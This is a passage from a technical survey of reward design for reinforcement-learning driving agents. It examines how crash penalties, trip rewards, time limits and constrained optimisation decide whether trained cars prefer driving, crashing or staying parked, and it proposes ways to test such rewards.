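Once a reward pays for progress, the designer has to decide how much a crash should cost compared with a finished trip. As in the earlier example of a beginner, suppose that a finished trip pays w, a crash costs 1 and nobody hits a parked car. Driving then scores higher than parking if the chance of a crash, p, is low enough:

p < w/(1 + w)

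The right-hand side is the indifference point, the crash rate at which the reward values driving and staying parked equally:

| Payment for a finished trip, w | Driving beats parking if the car crashes on fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trip in 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 trip in 11 |
| 0.01 | 1 trip in 101 |
| 0.000001 | about 1 trip in a million |

With w = 1, a car that crashes on 49 per cent of its trips still scores higher than a parked one, whereas with w = 0.000001, only a car that almost never crashes does. But with the smaller w, a beginner that crashes on half its trips loses about 0.5 points per trip by driving, and even perfect driving would gain it only a millionth of a point. It will probably park and stay parked, like the agents that stopped early in training.

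*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres across the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. For 10-kilometre trips, these rates equal one crash in 80,000 trips and one in 2,480. To put the indifference point at the national rate, a designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 80,000 times the reward for a finished trip.

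The indifference point does not predict how often a trained agent will crash. With w = 1, avoiding a crash is worth 2 points, because the agent keeps the point for the trip and avoids losing another as a penalty, so a capable agent still has good reason to drive carefully. The indifference point matters most when the agent cannot reduce the risk. If the road is so icy that even the best driver would crash on 30 per cent of trips, setting off scores 0.4 on average and staying at home scores 0.

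### Three drives and nine reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them in depth. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they asked the other papers' authors for the missing details. For nine of the rewards, they could then estimate the returns of three test drives: one in which the car crashes halfway, one in which it stays parked and one in which it arrives. In the tenth paper, collisions appeared to be impossible.

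Seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash above the parked car. The table shows two of these seven and the two that passed. The first comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, and the second from CIRL, a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The third comes from LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, and the fourth trained a car to cross intersections where it could not see all the traffic.

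| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that does the maximum damage. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but a car travelling at 60 km/h regains them in less than 0.2 seconds. These rewards have the opposite flaw to the safety-only reward, because setting off scores higher than standing still even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

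Knox and colleagues give a crash return of −516 for LeTS-Drive, apparently because they left out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The table instead shows the value from the reward formula, which also fits the indifference point they report.

They calculate indifference points from the same three returns, but use p for the chance of success. With p as the chance of a crash, as elsewhere here, the formula is

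p = (arrival − parked) / (arrival − crash)

If completing a trip returns w, parking returns 0 and crashing returns −1, the break-even crash rate is again w/(1 + w). For the intersection reward, the break-even rate is 1.8/10.9 = 0.165, so driving scores higher than parking unless the car crashes on more than about one trip in six. For LeTS-Drive, the break-even rate is about one trip in 26.

Knox and colleagues convert these limits to distances to compare them with human driving. At the indifference point, a car completes (1 − p)/p trips for every crash, plus half of the trip that ends in the crash. The intersection trips are about 20 metres long and the LeTS-Drive trips about 40, which gives 0.11 and 1.02 kilometres per crash.

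None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States. Knox and colleagues estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the age group's usual rate by 37 to account for the alcohol. Even under the strictest reward, LeTS-Drive's, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would earn more reward by driving than by parking.

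The comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, the returns depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But these differences could hardly explain a factor of 2,000, and the finding that seven rewards gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked doesn't rely on human statistics.

The indifference point also depends on the time limit. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 at every step, so a parked car loses 1 point in a 20-second episode and 3 points in a 60-second one. If the other two returns stay the same, the longer limit raises the indifference point from 17 to 35 per cent. Longer episodes therefore let driving outscore parking at a higher crash rate, even with the same reward weights.

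### The same test on newer rewards

The rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in depth date from 2017 to 2020. The table below applies their test to the safety-only reward and three newer ones from the previous section, without discounting and on the assumption that a crash ends the trip.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Driving is better if the crash rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
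| Safety-only | −1 | 0 | 0 | never better |
| CaRL in CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | always better |
| CaRL in nuPlan, with survival bonus | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 79% |
| Goal 1, collision 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 57% |

CaRL's reward in CARLA fails the test, although it produced one of the better learned planners. An agent that can finish the route still has a strong reason not to crash, because it would lose the points for the rest of the route. An agent trained on a reward that fails the test can therefore still drive well, but the designer cannot rely on that reward to keep the car parked when a trip is too dangerous to make.

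The last reward in the table comes from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* and has the loophole described earlier. A car that hits something once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25, more than the 0 for staying parked. If every car that crashed did this, driving would score higher than parking at any crash rate.

Two details narrow this loophole. The simulator can penalise a car more than once in an episode, and a second penalty lowers the total to −0.5. The agents also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the value of a goal that comes well after the collision. Bumping into something and then arriving n steps later is better than parking only if

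0.99ⁿ > 0.75

This holds for up to 28 steps, or 2.8 seconds. If the goal is further away than that, the agent gets a higher discounted return by staying parked than by colliding on its way there, even though colliding gives the higher undiscounted total.

The trained policy's published collision rate of 0.44 per cent includes many vehicles that started next to their goals and only had to stay there. Among vehicles that had to drive more than two metres, 99.4 per cent reached their goals, 0.5 per cent collided and 0.6 per cent left the road. An agent earns 0.75 more for arriving without a collision than for arriving with one, so it has no reason to exploit the loophole if it can avoid colliding.

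The paper reports more collisions among vehicles with distant goals, which tried to squeeze past others before the nine seconds ran out. The reward may have encouraged this, but those scenes were also harder. Overall, the agents crashed about once every 30 minutes of driving, which the paper describes as well below human ability.

### Whether heavy penalties stop agents from learning

A designer who reads these results might simply raise the collision penalty. The usual objection is that an agent which cannot yet drive will then learn to stay parked. With a payment of 1 for a finished trip, driving is better than parking only if the collision penalty is below (1 − p)/p:

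| Agent's current crash rate | Largest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Moderately heavy penalties did not stop the agents of Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*. They trained three policies by self-play in PufferDrive, with 1 point for reaching the goal and the same penalty for a collision as for leaving the road:

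| Penalty | Reached the goal safely | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy trained with the heaviest penalty, 3, was both the safest and the most successful. By the formula above, standing still is the better choice under that penalty for a policy that crashes on more than a quarter of its trips, and policies early in training surely crash more often than that. These agents may have learned to drive anyway because their trips were short and random driving sometimes reached a goal. A penalty of 3 is also far below the 80,000 that would match the human crash rate, so the experiment does not show that agents could learn under a realistic penalty.

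Knox and colleagues' first answer to the objection is to start training from a policy that already drives well. An agent that crashes on one trip in a thousand can face a crash penalty of several hundred and still gain by driving. The starting policy could come from imitation or from earlier training with a smaller penalty.

Their other answer is to raise the penalty as the agent improves. They treat the reward with the final penalty as the true reward and the lighter early penalties as temporary help with learning, so the schedule does not change which behaviour is best under the final penalty. The designer has to keep the penalty below the limit in the table above, or parking becomes the better choice again. This gets harder as the agent improves, because crashes become too rare to measure easily. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent crashes on fewer than one trip in 80,000, a researcher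 would need about 240,000 trips without a crash.

Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, used such a schedule to train cars and lorries on simulated motorways. During training, the penalties for collisions and for hitting the road's edge rose to 2.69 times their starting values, while a reward for getting closer to the goal faded to zero. The scenes also became denser, with more lane changes. In 512 recorded German motorway scenes that the policy had not trained on, 96.3 per cent of vehicles reached their goals without causing a collision. Without the schedules, only 83.9 per cent did, and the share that hit the road's edge rose from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much the rising penalty contributed, because they removed the changes to the reward and the scenes together.

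Their reward also heavily penalizes parking, because at every step it subtracts 0.07 times the difference between the vehicle's speed and its target speed. If the formula uses metres per second, a stationary vehicle with a target speed of 20 loses 1.4 points per step, more than the starting penalty of 1 for a collision. These agents had little reason to park, so their success does not show that a schedule alone would have kept them moving.

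Sisask and colleagues draw the reward weights at random, so they don't need to settle on a single collision penalty. Vehicles with a low collision weight have an incentive to drive even when they crash often, and what the shared network learns from their driving may also help those with a high weight. The network takes the weights as input, so the designer can choose a high collision weight after training.

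### Constrained optimisation

A designer can also set a limit on crashes and let the training algorithm find the penalty. The task is then to maximise the reward for progress, J_R, while keeping the expected number of crashes per trip, J_C, at or below a limit d. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to do this. It combines the two quantities into

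L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The policy learns to make L as large as possible. The multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as the collision penalty. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts it with a step size α:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

If the agent crashes more often than the limit allows, λ rises and increases the penalty for each crash. If it crashes less often, λ falls. The designer chooses a crash rate, which can be compared directly with human driving, instead of a penalty whose effect is hard to foresee.

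This method can get a parked agent moving again. A parked car has no crashes, so λ keeps falling until driving earns more reward than parking. This takes a long time when the crash limit is strict. Suppose the limit d is 0.01 and an agent early in training crashes on half its trips. Each round of driving raises λ by 0.49α and each round of parking lowers it by 0.01α, so the agent has to stay parked for 49 rounds to undo one round of driving. With a limit of one crash in 80,000 trips, it would have to stay parked for about 40,000 rounds.

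The method still needs a reward for progress. If J_R is always zero, standing still remains optimal, because a parked car meets any limit and no other policy earns more reward.

Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, applied the method to lane keeping with Duckiebots, small robot cars that drive on model roads. They rewarded distance and set limits on collisions and on drifting from the lane centre. In simulation, they compared this with PPO using fixed weights, once with a discrete set of actions and once with continuous steering and speed:

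| Method | Distance | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, discrete | 46.6 | 0.38 |
| Constrained, discrete | 69.0 | 0.17 |
| Fixed weights, continuous | 51.3 | 0.34 |
| Constrained, continuous | 62.4 | 0.05 |

The constrained agents drove further and collided less, but neither version met the collision limit of 0.02. The averages come from only two training runs, and the distances in the continuous version varied widely. The minus sign in the paper's formula for adjusting λ is presumably a misprint, because it would lower the collision penalty whenever the car exceeded the limit.

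Results in CARLA were much weaker. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave PPO limits based on formal rules, such as always avoiding collisions, and tested the agents in Town 2. A standard Lagrangian version of PPO completed 8 per cent of its routes on average. Their method also completed 8 per cent with a strict limit, and 24 per cent with a looser one. They conclude that their method balances safety and progress, but an agent that completes only a quarter of its route still drives very poorly.

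Training lasted only 100,000 steps, a tenth as long as in the Town 2 comparison by Wasif and colleagues, so the agents may have needed more training. The final values of λ were between 0 and 0.03, which suggests that the collision penalty was not holding them back. One variant with only a loose collision limit completed 27 per cent of its routes, but the standard deviation across three runs was 30 percentage points. These results are therefore weak evidence of which constraints work best.

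A team can also combine constraints with a good starting policy. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) fine-tunes an existing planner against simulated attackers and adjusts the multipliers as it trains. One purpose of the constraints is to stop the planner from escaping an attacker by driving off the road.

### Testing a reward before and after training

Before any training, a designer can do a first test on paper by calculating the returns of a parked car, a car that crashes halfway and a car that arrives, using the same discount factor, time limit and rules for ending an episode as in training. A car that crashes at once, one that crawls, and one that hits something but still arrives are also worth including, because each exposed a loophole in a reward described earlier. If the parked car scores as well as the one that arrives, the reward gives the agent no reason to drive, however long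 it trains.

After training, the researcher should report progress as well as failure rates, because a parked car can get a perfect score on a test that counts only collisions and departures from the road. Running a parked car through the test scenes is an easy way to find out what it would score. Even a measure of arrivals can be misleading if the scenes are too easy. Wu and colleagues found that the car recording the data never moves in 20 per cent of the scenes in Waymo's open dataset, so a parked car matches the human driver perfectly in those scenes.

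A score that combines safety and progress can still reward an agent for stopping early. A car that never moves gets a CARLA driving score of zero. But suppose an agent commits one infraction per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route, and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.6. It scores 6.0 if it stops after one kilometre, a maximum of 7.2 after two, 6.5 after three and 0.6 if it finishes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard changed the penalty to give agents a stronger incentive to finish the route.

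If training includes an imitation term, the researcher should repeat the training without that term and change nothing else. If the car then drives a much shorter distance, the incentive to drive was coming from the human recordings.

The remaining test is to compare replayed with reactive traffic. The researcher can place a stationary car in the lane in both kinds of traffic and count how often other vehicles hit it, which gives q, the crash risk of a parked car. With q included, driving is better than parking whenever

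p < (w + q)/(1 + w)

With w = 0.01 and q = 0.3, as in the earlier replay example, driving is better up to a crash rate of 31 per cent. If the traffic always brakes in time, the limit drops to 1 per cent. An agent trained only in replay may therefore never have faced the choice that the reward creates in reactive traffic, so the researcher should train agents in both. Some simulators make this easy. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, lets the researcher set the share of vehicles that repeat their recorded movements while the rest follow the learned policy.

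Test results also depend on how the reactive traffic drives. Wu and colleagues tested an IDM-based planner in the same recorded starting scenes with different drivers around it. It reached its goal safely in 97 per cent of scenes among other IDM cars, but in only 85 per cent among the self-play drivers trained with a collision penalty of 0.1. Its rate of at-fault collisions was 0.1 per cent in both tests, and its total collision rate rose by only 3.5 percentage points. Most of the other failures were probably cars that did not reach their goal, and a test that counted only collisions would have missed them.
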